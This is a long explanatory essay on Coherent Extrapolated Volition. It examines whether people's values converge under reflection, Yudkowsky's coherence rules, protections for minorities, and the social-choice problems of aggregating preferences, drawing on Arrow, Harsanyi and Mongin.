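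MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they expect the moral truth to strike most people as weird and even alien. People might learn it and not care, or they might avoid learning it because it would make them care. CEV solves the second problem by having the AI model people as if they already knew what the AI knows, but the modelled people might still not care.

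If there are no such truths, people have to choose their own ways of reflecting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this leaves too many open choices, which they call "free parameters", for everyone to choose alike. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

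Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, and how far to move from your original views. The Beisbart simulations required choosing weights for things like these, and a person who wants to reflect well has no obvious way to tell which weights are correct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard for agreement because they believe that most possible futures fall far short of the best ones, so even a small disagreement about what is best could leave each side without most of what it values. CEV can make use of much less agreement. If Mia and Noah agreed only about curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, an AI could do both and leave the rest open. Their remaining disagreement would matter once the AI had done both, or sooner if an early choice ruled out something one of them wanted later. Bargaining might then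 help, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, but it wouldn't make Mia's and Noah's values more alike.

### Expecting disagreement to last

Some researchers would rather not rely on convergence. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object that CEV treats moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They think some disagreements about values have deeper causes. Societies function anyway because they have laws, courts, legislatures and social norms for handling conflict.

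Leibo and colleagues discuss a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. The fundamentalists consider how they would argue with an atheist who was building it instead, and both sides refrain from imposing their own morality. Leibo and colleagues interpret this as the two sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. But the two sides may have agreed only on a fair procedure, and each may like it because they expect to win, in which case at least one will be disappointed. A commenter on Armstrong's post mocks the attitude that people who reject one's ideology had bad childhoods or never checked their premises, and so will "of course" get over it in CEV.

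In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that rational people in ideal conditions would eventually converge on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They ask instead "How can we live together?" and propose AI systems that fit their local context and keep adapting to it, that communities can customise, and that are governed by many overlapping authorities.

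They describe convergence as something to study empirically and argue that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. People differ, for example, over whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need or effort. This is good evidence about ordinary learning, but CEV involves more learning than anyone has yet had. The axiom also fits Yudkowsky's hopes better than his definition, since he accepts that people's volitions might not cohere.

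Their alternative also needs some agreement. People may obey a judge they disagree with because they accept the court's authority, but if they don't accept it, the state has to force them. Communities could customise their AI systems only within limits set by the wider society, and people may disagree about those limits. Letting each community follow its own norms would also allow any community that cages chimpanzees to keep doing so.

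In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose AI that avoids harm and also actively helps people flourish. They treat CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They aim at the more immediate goals of many different people and communities, who would decide for themselves what flourishing means. They want AI systems to draw on four kinds of theory about the good life, which emphasise happiness, getting what you want, goods such as close relationships, and exercising virtues such as courage.

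This is a sensible approach for an AI that helps people with their health or education, because the four kinds of theory usually recommend similar things there. Mia and Noah similarly agree when they both want to cure malaria. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the theories will recommend increasingly different lives as AI becomes more powerful, and somebody will have to choose between the theories or look for lives that do well on several of them.

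### What evidence could favour either side

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite apparent evidence of convergence from the World Values Survey, which shows people's values becoming more secular and more concerned with self-expression as their societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. But they suggest three explanations that don't involve better moral reasoning. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, when other values could easily have spread instead. Modern economies may favour liberal values, or countries may conform to make trade easier and war less likely.

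Changes that people make to their own disadvantage, and without pressure, would be harder to explain in these ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't protest or organise. If people in very different cultures learned the same facts about chickens and independently decided to stop eating them, that would be some evidence that reflection brings values together. If the best-informed and most thoughtful people in each culture kept reaching different conclusions, that would be evidence against it.

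Researchers could look for the same pattern on other questions by giving separate groups from different moral traditions the same facts and arguments and following them for years. If Smith's original hope was right, the groups' ultimate values should become more alike. If Armstrong is right, the groups should agree fairly well about how to treat a neighbour but much less about how to design a world, even after long reflection.

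Experiments on AI systems are quicker, though it is unclear how much they reveal about people. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models debated everyday moral dilemmas. When they reached a consensus, the values they cited also became more similar, and some models adopted values their opponent had raised first. This suggests models can come to agree about reasons as well as verdicts. But the values a model cites may not have produced its verdict, and models that learned from similar human writing may find it easier to agree than people from different cultures would.

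A very capable AI could test convergence more directly by comparing the simulations it would use to measure each person's spread. Suppose it runs a thousand simulations each for Mia and Noah. If Mia decides to push the man off the bridge in 990 of hers and Noah does so in only 10 of his, their values still differ after reflection. If both push him in 990, they have converged. If both push him in 500, their extrapolations are just as alike, but the AI still has no answer to act on. In that last case, an AI that ran only one simulation of each person would find them disagreeing half the time, and might mistake chance for a conflict of values.

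## Acting only where people agree

If Mia would still push the man off the bridge after years of learning and reflection, and Noah would still refuse, the AI must either take a side or leave the question alone. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, it would mostly leave the question alone, acting only where people's wishes cohere and otherwise letting them carry on as before. Nobody has to change their mind for this to work, but some people may benefit much more than others from things staying as they are.

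### What raises and lowers coherence

Coherence on a question rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree. It also rises when supporters feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish. Opponents with muddled views lower it less than opponents with clear views, and people with no opinion don't affect it.

A small group can therefore block a much larger one. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but an invented example shows how the weighing could work. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a town would quite like a firework display every night, though most of them also complain about the noise. Another 10 dread the noise and are sure they don't want the displays, and the remaining 30 don't care. We could score each side by multiplying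 its number of people by the strength and clarity of their preference.

| | People | Strength | Clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the display | 60 | 1 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Against the display | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 45 |

The AI doesn't put on the display. If the 60 people thought about the noise and decided they could live with it, their clarity might rise to 0.9 and their score to 54, which would put them slightly ahead. (All this assumes that an AI can measure one person's strength of feeling against another's, which is a hard problem in itself.)

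The 10 people have stopped the AI from acting, but they haven't gained control of it. If they also wanted it to confiscate everyone's private fireworks, they would need coherence for that wish too. People who enjoy letting off fireworks would count against it, so the AI might do neither.

### Why stopping something needs less agreement

Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. In the town, the AI could count opposition double, so the 10 opponents would score 90 and the 60 supporters would fail even with a score of 54. The case for this bias is that a very powerful AI could do enormous damage by acting on a wish it had misread, but if it wrongly held back, people could often still get what they want another way.

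He also wanted the amount of agreement required to depend on how much of the future an action rules out. If there were a hundred possible futures, preventing one would leave ninety-nine, while steering humanity into one would rule out the other ninety-nine. So an AI could prevent a narrow disaster with fairly modest agreement, but would need very broad agreement to make everyone live in one kind of society.

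Distance, muddle and spread should also weaken an instruction to "do this" much faster than an instruction "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the prediction is wrong, we lose very little by protecting them.

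It is less clear how to count futures in a real dispute. An AI that stopped people from keeping chimpanzees in cages would rule out one practice among many thousands, but to someone who runs a zoo, it would rule out nearly every future they had planned for. Yudkowsky doesn't provide a way to count, so people who disagree about cages could also disagree about how much agreement a ban should require.

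### Predicting a population

Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. Yudkowsky thought this could still leave the AI with something to do, because a whole population may be easier to predict than an individual. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without knowing whether a particular person would. He thought that might be enough if people wanted only emergency help from the AI, rather than the best possible decision for everyone.

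This works if people's uncertainties are largely independent. If each of eight billion people separately has an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree will be almost exactly 80%. But if everyone's agreement depends on the same unpredictable event, such as whether a brilliant book gets written, there might be an 80% chance that nearly everyone agrees and a 20% chance that hardly anyone does, which would make the population as hard to predict as one person. Modelling people as they grow up together increases this concern because they influence one another.

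### When nothing coheres

The AI can ignore the places where people's extrapolated volitions conflict. But if they conflict everywhere, so that people don't even agree about not being eaten by a paperclip-making AI, Arbital says the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolated volition and should think again. It argues that there must be some way to help a large group of people, such as giving the starving ones pizza with a topping they currently like. If a theory implies that this doesn't help them because their preferences aren't perfectly coherent, that is a reason to doubt the theory.

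In 2004, Yudkowsky was more willing to accept that humanity might not want anything coherent. He warned against replacing the question of what humanity wants with an easier one just to get an answer. But he thought "want" had more than one reasonable definition, and that designers could try a few of them.

If designers try enough definitions, they will eventually find one that produces agreement, whether or not people really agree. Yudkowsky therefore limited the search. Designers should look only for coherence, not for results they happen to like. They should try a small number of possibilities, accept one that is good enough, and not force agreement where none exists. Somebody he calls a Last Judge should also check that the answer makes sense.

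He suggests, for example, extrapolating far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree with each other and don't conflict with warnings from their more distant selves. If that fails, the AI tries a different order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it stops. The search is small, but it varies how far to extrapolate, so it could find agreement by moving people further from what they want now. If Armstrong is right that coherence gets harder with more extrapolation, extrapolating further wouldn't help.

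Yudkowsky set a separate limit for programmers who reject the outcome and want to start again with a different method. He would allow them "at least three tries", which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (choosing between two options is one bit, and choosing among four is two bits). He thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen outcomes.

Arbital similarly warns against taking a dozen tries. The version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every definition the designers think of is bad, but each has a 5% chance of looking fine when they check it. The chance that they approve a bad definition is 14% after three tries and 46% after twelve.

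### How compromise can block better rules

Yudkowsky made the coherence rules optional in the initial dynamic because requiring compromise can block better rules. Suppose the programmers start the AI with a rule that any change to its rules needs 90% agreement, and 85% of extrapolated humanity would prefer a threshold of 70%. The change itself needs 90%, so the programmers' rule stays in force even though only 15% of people want to keep it.

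Making the rules optional avoids this, but a rule that obstructs improvements may also protect people. If the 85% can change the threshold to 70%, they may then be able to pass measures that the other 15% had been blocking, including ones that would badly hurt the 15%.

### Love and hatred

Yudkowsky's comparison with laser light suggests that these rules would favour kindness, because loving wishes would add up and hatreds would cancel out.

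Wishes add up when they call for the same thing, whether or not they are kind. The wishes of two groups who hate each other cancel, but if the Greens and the Blues both hate the Reds, their wishes to harm the Reds add up just as well as Gandhi's and King's wishes to help people. Loving wishes can also cancel, as when one sister wants the doctors to prolong their dying mother's life and the other wants them to let her die in peace.

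The Reds still have some protection, because they will oppose the plan very strongly. Suppose, with invented scores like those for the fireworks, that 80 Greens and Blues have a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5, since many of them are a little ashamed of their hatred. They score 80. The 20 Reds, with a strength of 10 and a clarity of 0.9, score 180 and block the plan. But with 95 Greens and Blues and only 5 Reds, the scores would be 95 and 45. Even if the AI counted opposition double, the Reds would reach only 90 and lose. A rule like this protects large minorities better than small ones, although small minorities usually need more protection.

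Extrapolation might solve the problem before the AI combines anyone's preferences. If the Greens and Blues are like Fred, they will disown their hatred once they understand it. But some people may think their hatred is justified. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. He also notes that if an AI simply followed majorities, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything to everyone else.

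Cederborg proposes a different protection, in which the AI would consider a preference about a particular person only if the preference showed concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the Greens' and Blues' wish to hurt the Reds, however many Greens and Blues there were.

The rule's effect depends on what makes a preference "about" someone. If you want your neighbour to stop keeping chimpanzees in cages, your wish is partly about him, but he may not approve of the AI considering it, and you may not be thinking of his well-being. A broad reading of the rule would let him keep the chimpanzees caged, while a narrow one might allow the fanatics' wish to count if it were described as being about justice. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would protect the heretics, which seems right. The chimpanzees would get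 no protection of their own, because the rule covers only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates.

Yudkowsky refused to build guaranteed rights into the initial dynamic. He thought he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten, but he guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself. The minimum standard proposed in *Position* would stop an AI from lying to the Reds, whatever anyone wanted, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the AI from harming them openly.

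### Doing nothing also favours someone

In the fireworks example, there would be no display unless the AI put one on. Suppose instead that the townspeople already let off fireworks every night, and the 10 people who dread the noise want the AI to stop them. Everyone feels the same as before, but if the AI does nothing, the town now gets noise every night instead of quiet, so inaction favors whichever side already has what it wants.

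Private tastes such as pizza toppings don't raise this problem, but fireworks and caged chimpanzees do.

Voting rules that require more than a simple majority have the same problem. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that these rules usually come with a default option, which wins if nothing else gets enough votes, even if nobody voted for it. Sometimes the default is justified. Most people think a criminal court should acquit unless the case against the defendant is very strong. But in a civil trial, such as a dispute between neighbours over a fence, neither side deserves an advantage, so the court decides on the balance of probabilities.

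Requiring the same large majority for each option is one way to try to be fair, but it can end in a tie even when one option has more votes. Goodin and List prove that no voting rule can avoid all such ties while also giving minorities a veto and treating both options alike.

Suppose that 60 people want to ban the caging of chimpanzees, 40 want to allow it, and any group of 40 can veto an option it dislikes. The 40 can veto the ban and the 60 can veto permission, so neither option wins. You could break the deadlock by making one option the default, but then you would no longer be treating the two options alike. Or you could let the 60 decide, but that would take away the minority's veto.

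The coherence rules still allow something like a veto. If they treat both options alike, they will often produce no decision, which in practice means that the chimpanzees stay wherever they already are, in cages or out of them. Goodin and List quote the political philosopher Brian Barry's complaint about such rules, that the status quo couldn't get the required majority either.

For matters that can't stay open, Goodin and List suggest letting judges decide by extrapolating from existing decisions, or letting each member of a federation decide for itself. Local decisions would work well for shop opening hours but wouldn't satisfy somebody who thinks caging chimpanzees is a crime everywhere.

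### Can everyone have a veto?

Some economists have defended giving everyone a veto. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock discuss a driller whose equipment is more modern than his neighbours'. Their drilling imposes costs on him, so he may favour collective limits. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, the others could give him an unfair one. He can be sure that others won't impose costs on him only if every decision needs everyone's consent.

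But if limits on drilling need everyone's consent, any one neighbour can block them and keep drilling. The driller's veto protects him from bad quotas but leaves him exposed to the problem that made him want quotas. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that consensual decision is logically unattainable for reasons like this, and that people can't avoid being vulnerable to others' authority. He notes that a requirement of unanimous agreement would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if giving it up would feed your sick child.

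CEV would do better than unanimity here. The coat's owner might give it up if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be. If he still refused, his fondness for one more coat would be weak opposition to a parent's wish to feed a child. The hard cases are those in which both sides still care deeply after extrapolation.

Leaving a question open also needn't settle it for good. People who object to cages can keep trying to persuade everyone else, and the AI can act later if they succeed. A wrong answer imposed by the AI might be much harder to undo. This is a good reason for caution, but the delay isn't neutral, because some chimpanzees will die in their cages in the meantime.

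Keeping options open can require the AI to intervene, so it is a different rule from not interfering. One group might want to cut down an ancient forest that another group wants to keep. If the AI does nothing, the loggers can settle the dispute permanently by felling the trees. If it stops them, the choice stays open, but the conservationists get what they want for as long as the dispute lasts.

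One alternative is to look for agreement about reasons instead of actions. In a draft chapter of *Public Reason and Political Community*, Lister discusses the idea that governments should be able to justify their actions to all their citizens. If a government must do nothing whenever it can't justify acting, the result tends to be fairly libertarian. Lister prefers to exclude the contested reasons and let the government decide based on the others.

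An AI deciding how chimpanzees should be treated could similarly ignore both the claim that God gave humans dominion over animals and the claim that apes have the same rights as people. It would consider only reasons that everyone accepts, such as the pain of being caged and the value of medical research. It would then have grounds for a decision and wouldn't have to favour the status quo. But people might object if the AI ignored the reasons they cared about most, and the remaining reasons might not settle how much pain a cure is worth.

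### Two people and two apples

Some conflicts would disappear if resources were more plentiful. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want at least one apple. They have no disagreement if there are two apples, but conflict may be inevitable if there is only one. Sarma concludes that an AI with the right goals has to find outcomes that satisfy everyone, which doesn't require making them agree about everything. Whether it can do so depends partly on the resources available.

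A very capable AI might make many things far more plentiful, which could end a lot of today's conflicts without changing anyone's values. For example, Rosa, Sam and Tom are arguing about how much of their garden to pave for parking. If they had a second plot next door, they could park there and keep the whole lawn.

Having more of something helps when people want it for themselves, but it can make things worse when they care about what other people do. A vegetarian who thinks nobody should eat pepperoni would be worse off if there were more of it.

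A commenter on the Arbital article similarly argues that growing resources would settle conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives, but that many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, which also take resources to satisfy. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people could need every star in it, which would conflict with the wishes of someone who wants to leave every star untouched.

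With enough resources, an AI might try to give each person a separate world to run as they liked. Yudkowsky considered and rejected basing the initial dynamic on individual wishes in this way. A collective arrangement can later become an individual one, but he thought the reverse would be impossible, so any mistake in the rules for how people's worlds interact would be permanent.

He also wondered what such an arrangement would do for babies. A six-month-old's own volition might not include growing into an adult human, so an AI that followed it could turn the baby into a very advanced infant. The parents would be heartbroken. But if the AI raised the baby to be human, it would be following the parents' wishes rather than the baby's. Somebody has to decide how the baby will grow up, because leaving the matter alone is also a decision.

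Separate worlds wouldn't satisfy everyone else either. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that lets people do whatever they want with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Someone who cares about those minds would still want to stop the torture, however pleasant her own world was.

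## Weighing how strongly people care

Yudkowsky's test for coherence takes account of how strongly people feel, so the 10 people who dread fireworks could outweigh 60 who quite like them. Arbital concludes from this that vegans and animal-rights activists needn't seize control of the procedure to see animals protected. Most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

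If this is right, it removes one reason to fight over who controls the AI. But the AI would have to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, and different ways of comparing can produce different winners.

### Ninety bacon eaters and ten activists

Suppose a village of 100 people keeps its pigs in tiny crates. This makes bacon slightly cheaper, which is worth 1 to each of 90 villagers. The other 10 can't bear the cruelty, and each of them loses 20. The total is 90 − 200 = −110, so an AI that adds up gains and losses would end the practice. It would do so as long as each of the 10 lost more than 9.

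The sum doesn't include the pigs' own suffering. If only one villager objected, the total would be 99 − 20 = +79 and the crates would stay, even though each pig would suffer just as much.

The AI could extrapolate the pigs as well, but Arbital argues against including other mammals. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated volitions can give them one, whereas designers who built it in from the start might be making a permanent mistake. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. And people who don't care about animals could fairly complain that the designers had taken sides. Arbital therefore thinks it reasonable that activists should have to use up some of their influence on protecting animals, which leaves them less for other things they want. (A plain sum doesn't charge them anything. That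 takes a rule that limits each person's influence, such as the parliamentary model with its vote-trading delegates.)

A majority can have strong preferences too. Arbital describes a case where 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would cheerfully live in a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. They might enjoy it so much that their gains outweighed everyone else's horror. In the village example, the village keeps the crates if each of the 90 gains more than about 2.2. A superintelligent AI could presumably make equally cheap bacon without crates, so people who only want bacon would lose nothing by giving them up. That wouldn't help with people who enjoy the cruelty itself.

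### The same feelings on different scales

The total of −110 depends on a gain of 1 meaning the same for a bacon eater as for an activist. One way to set a common scale is to treat everyone's total stakes as equal, so that the gap between the best and worst overall result, across all the issues the AI will decide, counts as 1 for each person. If cheap bacon is worth 0.05 to each of the 90 bacon eaters, and the 10 activists care about nothing except the pigs, the total is 4.5 for the practice and 10 against it. These are the original figures divided by 20, so the result is the same.

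If the AI instead fits each person's scale to this issue alone, so that the outcome they prefer counts as 1 and the other as 0, the crates win by 90 to 10. The AI is then back to counting how many people prefer each outcome, even though nobody's feelings about pigs or bacon have changed.

Equal total stakes favours people with a single passion, though it may sound like the fairer scale. An activist who also cares deeply about her children and her church might have only 0.3 left for the pigs. Ten activists like her would lose 3 to 4.5, even if each cared about pigs as much as the single-minded activists do. In return, they would have more say about children and churches.

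The scale also depends on which futures the AI considers. Suppose it adds some far better and far worse ones, including a galaxy full of pigs in crates. On the new scale, the value of cheap bacon in one village might shrink to 0.0005 for each eater, and that of the village's pigs to 0.001 for each activist. The crates would then win by 0.045 to 0.01. Whoever chooses the futures can therefore change the result without changing anyone's mind about the village.

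### Measuring strength of feeling

People compare each other's feelings all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of a Mozart concert ticket you can't use. When you decide which friend to give it to, you will probably ask who would enjoy it most. But you have direct access only to your own feelings, and many economists and philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are meaningless.

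Measuring how strongly one person feels about different outcomes is easier, because economists can ask about gambles. Rosa most wants the shared garden left unpaved and least wants it fully paved, so these outcomes have values of 1 and 0 for her. She then chooses between half paving for certain and a gamble between no paving and full paving. If she finds the two equally good when the gamble has a 30% chance of no paving, half paving is worth 0.3 to her. Paving the first half of the garden therefore lowers its value to her by 0.7, and paving the second half lowers it by a further 0.3.

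Economists call a set of numbers like this a *utility function*. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they were maximising the probability-weighted average of such numbers. But the end points of the scale are arbitrary, so running Rosa's from 0 to 5 would describe the same choices. Suppose Sam and Tom answer similar questions, and the AI adds up the results.

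| | No paving | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Total with Rosa's scale from 0 to 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Half paving ranks first on the first total, and no paving ranks first on the second. The AI can't determine which total to use from the neighbours' choices between gambles.

Gambles may not even measure strength of feeling within one person. Rosa's 0.3 might mean that she finds half a garden a poor substitute for a whole one, or just that she enjoys taking risks. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that these numbers merely reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed and thought the numbers could be useful in ethics.

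He also distinguishes comparing *differences*, such as how much the concert would add to each friend's happiness, from comparing *levels*, meaning how well off each friend is overall. Adding up gains and losses requires comparing only differences. Levels matter if the AI judges each outcome by its worst-off person, as one version of Rawls's theory does. Suppose each activist is at 80 without the crates and 60 with them, while each bacon eater is at 30 without them and 31 with them. Adding up still counts against the crates by 110. But the bacon eaters are the worst off either way, and they do slightly better with the crates, so Rawls's rule would keep them. The activists' strong feelings protect the pigs only under a rule that takes account of differences.

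### Finding a common unit

Harsanyi thinks people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same things because of their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, a single function could take any person's circumstances and characteristics and give that person's utility. He admits that nobody knows much about this function, so people will make mistakes when they compare utilities, especially those of people from very different cultures. But he points out that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. An AI with a detailed model of every mind should make fewer mistakes than people do.

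It would still need a unit. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* takes one from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If cheap bacon makes someone one noticeable step happier, and the crates make an activist 20 steps less happy, the total is −110 again.

This unit measures only happiness, but people care about things that hardly affect their happiness. An activist may live cheerfully in another country, never see the pigs, and still be willing to give up almost anything to free them. If the crates lower her happiness by two steps, ten activists like her have a total of 20 steps against the other side's 90, so they lose.

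*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *welfare preferences*, which are about a person's own well-being, from preferences that take everything into account, including morality. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show whether they think it should. Arbital's promise to animal activists holds only if the AI counts their moral preferences at full strength. But then it also has to count the Greens' and Blues' wish to harm the Reds, unless it has a rule like Cederborg's to exclude such wishes.

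Moral convictions may also be much harder to compare than pleasures. Harsanyi thinks sceptics, including the economist Lionel Robbins, greatly exaggerated how hard it is to compare ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. But he concedes he might never know whether admirers of very obscure abstract art really get great enjoyment from it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. That may be true of decisions about taxes or concert tickets, but the strength of people's convictions about animals, religion and the purpose of a society seems closer to the art case, and disagreements about these subjects are the most likely to survive extrapolation.

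### What rankings leave out

An AI could avoid comparing strength of feeling by using only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this leads to a different problem. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

1. if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
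2. the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two;
3. no single person's preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting meets all three, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. The three neighbours' votes formed a cycle until Tom learned that half the garden would hold two cars.

The *Borda count* avoids circles by giving each option points for its position in each person's ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that developers are in effect using this rule when they train a language model on comparisons from many different people. But the Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose 60 villagers want to keep the crates and 40 want to ban them, so a ban loses. Then a third option is added, letting the pigs roam through people's houses. The 60 rank this last, below a ban. The 40 rank it second, because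 they prefer it to keeping the crates. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the ban gets 140 points, the crates get 120 and the roaming pigs get 40, so adding an option that nobody put first has made the ban win.

That might be a better result, because it suggests how much the 40 hate the crates. But it is poor evidence, since a villager who mildly dislikes crates and is very fond of pigs would give the same ranking. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it would not apply to an AI that could compare how strongly people feel.

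### Harsanyi's weighted sum

By the 1950s, many economists thought it naive to define the good of society as the sum of people's utilities, since nobody had shown how to measure and compare them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered a new argument for this definition. It makes four assumptions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply to an AI: each person's choices between gambles fit a utility function; the AI's choices do too; everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is; and if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI.

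Harsanyi proved that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x for person i, and wᵢ is a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Dividing a cake shows why the AI has to add people's utilities. Suppose that Mia and Noah each value a whole cake at 1, half a cake at 0.5 and no cake at 0. If a coin toss decides who gets the whole cake, each of them has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as if they shared it equally. Since both are indifferent between the toss and sharing, an AI that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. Its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for "Mia gets it all" and "Noah gets it all", so its utility for sharing must be halfway between those two. The AI therefore can't value sharing more because it is fairer. Someone who thinks it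 should would have to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

The theorem does little to determine the weights. If unanimity means only that the AI must be indifferent when everybody else is, Mia's weight could even be negative, so the AI would count her gains as losses. If the AI must also side with anyone who prefers something when nobody objects, every weight has to be positive, but Mia's could still be 1 or 1,000.

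In the village, the total of −110 and the result of 90 to 10 are both weighted sums. The first gives everyone a weight of 1, while the second gives each activist a weight of 1/20, which turns a loss of 20 into a loss of 1. An AI could use either set of weights and satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. If you had to choose for the village without knowing which villager you were, with an equal chance of being each one, you would have a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. You would expect to lose 1.1, so you would vote against the crates. This is a good argument against giving anyone special treatment, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparison, because you can do the calculation only if you already know that being an activist in a village with crates is 20 times as bad as cheap bacon is good.

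People could also disagree about who should have a weight at all. A commenter on the Arbital article lists possibilities including equal weights for all living people, equal weights for every creature the AI could extrapolate, more weight for people with more influence today, and some weight for the dead or for future generations. The commenter doubts that any is the obvious choice.

### Two men who both expect to win

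The assumption that everyone agrees on probabilities is easy to overlook. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people have very different beliefs about how to get them. They use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel.

For each man, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel is worth 0, and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5. A man with these values will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. In the original example, each man is at least 85% sure he will win. If each is 90% sure, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so both want to fight.

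Respecting unanimity would mean letting the two men duel. But whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, so an AI that gives them equal weight can calculate that the total will be −4 without judging who is the better shot.

The AI could approve of the duel if it weighted the two men's interests very unequally. Suppose it fully accepts the first man's belief that he has a 90% chance of winning. He expects +0.4. On the same belief, the second man should expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4. The AI would have to count the first man's interests more than 11 times as heavily as the second man's for the total to be positive.

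### Why the AI can't respect every agreement

An AI that goes along with both men is therefore already close to taking orders from one of them. It would face many other choices like this one, and two theorems show that it would have little freedom in making them.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a group must take its beliefs from a single member if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that the group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, that it accepts any belief all its members share, and that it never picks an option if everyone would prefer another.

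*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) assumes that every person, and the agent that combines their preferences, obeys Savage's rules of rational choice. These rules, which include the sure-thing principle, imply that each of them has a set of probabilities and a utility function. If people's beliefs and values are different enough, in a technical sense, then respecting unanimous preferences leads to some form of dictatorship, in which the agent copies one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. A stronger version of unanimity requires the agent to side with anyone who has a preference that nobody opposes. No agent can meet this requirement when people differ this much. Even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may not care about something that matters to someone else.

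The trouble comes from agreements like the one to fight the duel. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows how to construct them. If two people rank two outcomes in opposite orders and disagree about whether an event is likely, a gamble on that event can give each person their preferred outcome in the case they expect. Both will accept it, for opposite reasons. Under Savage's rules, any two people who differ in both beliefs and values will agree on infinitely many gambles like this.

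Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward. Others expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening traditions they love. He argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

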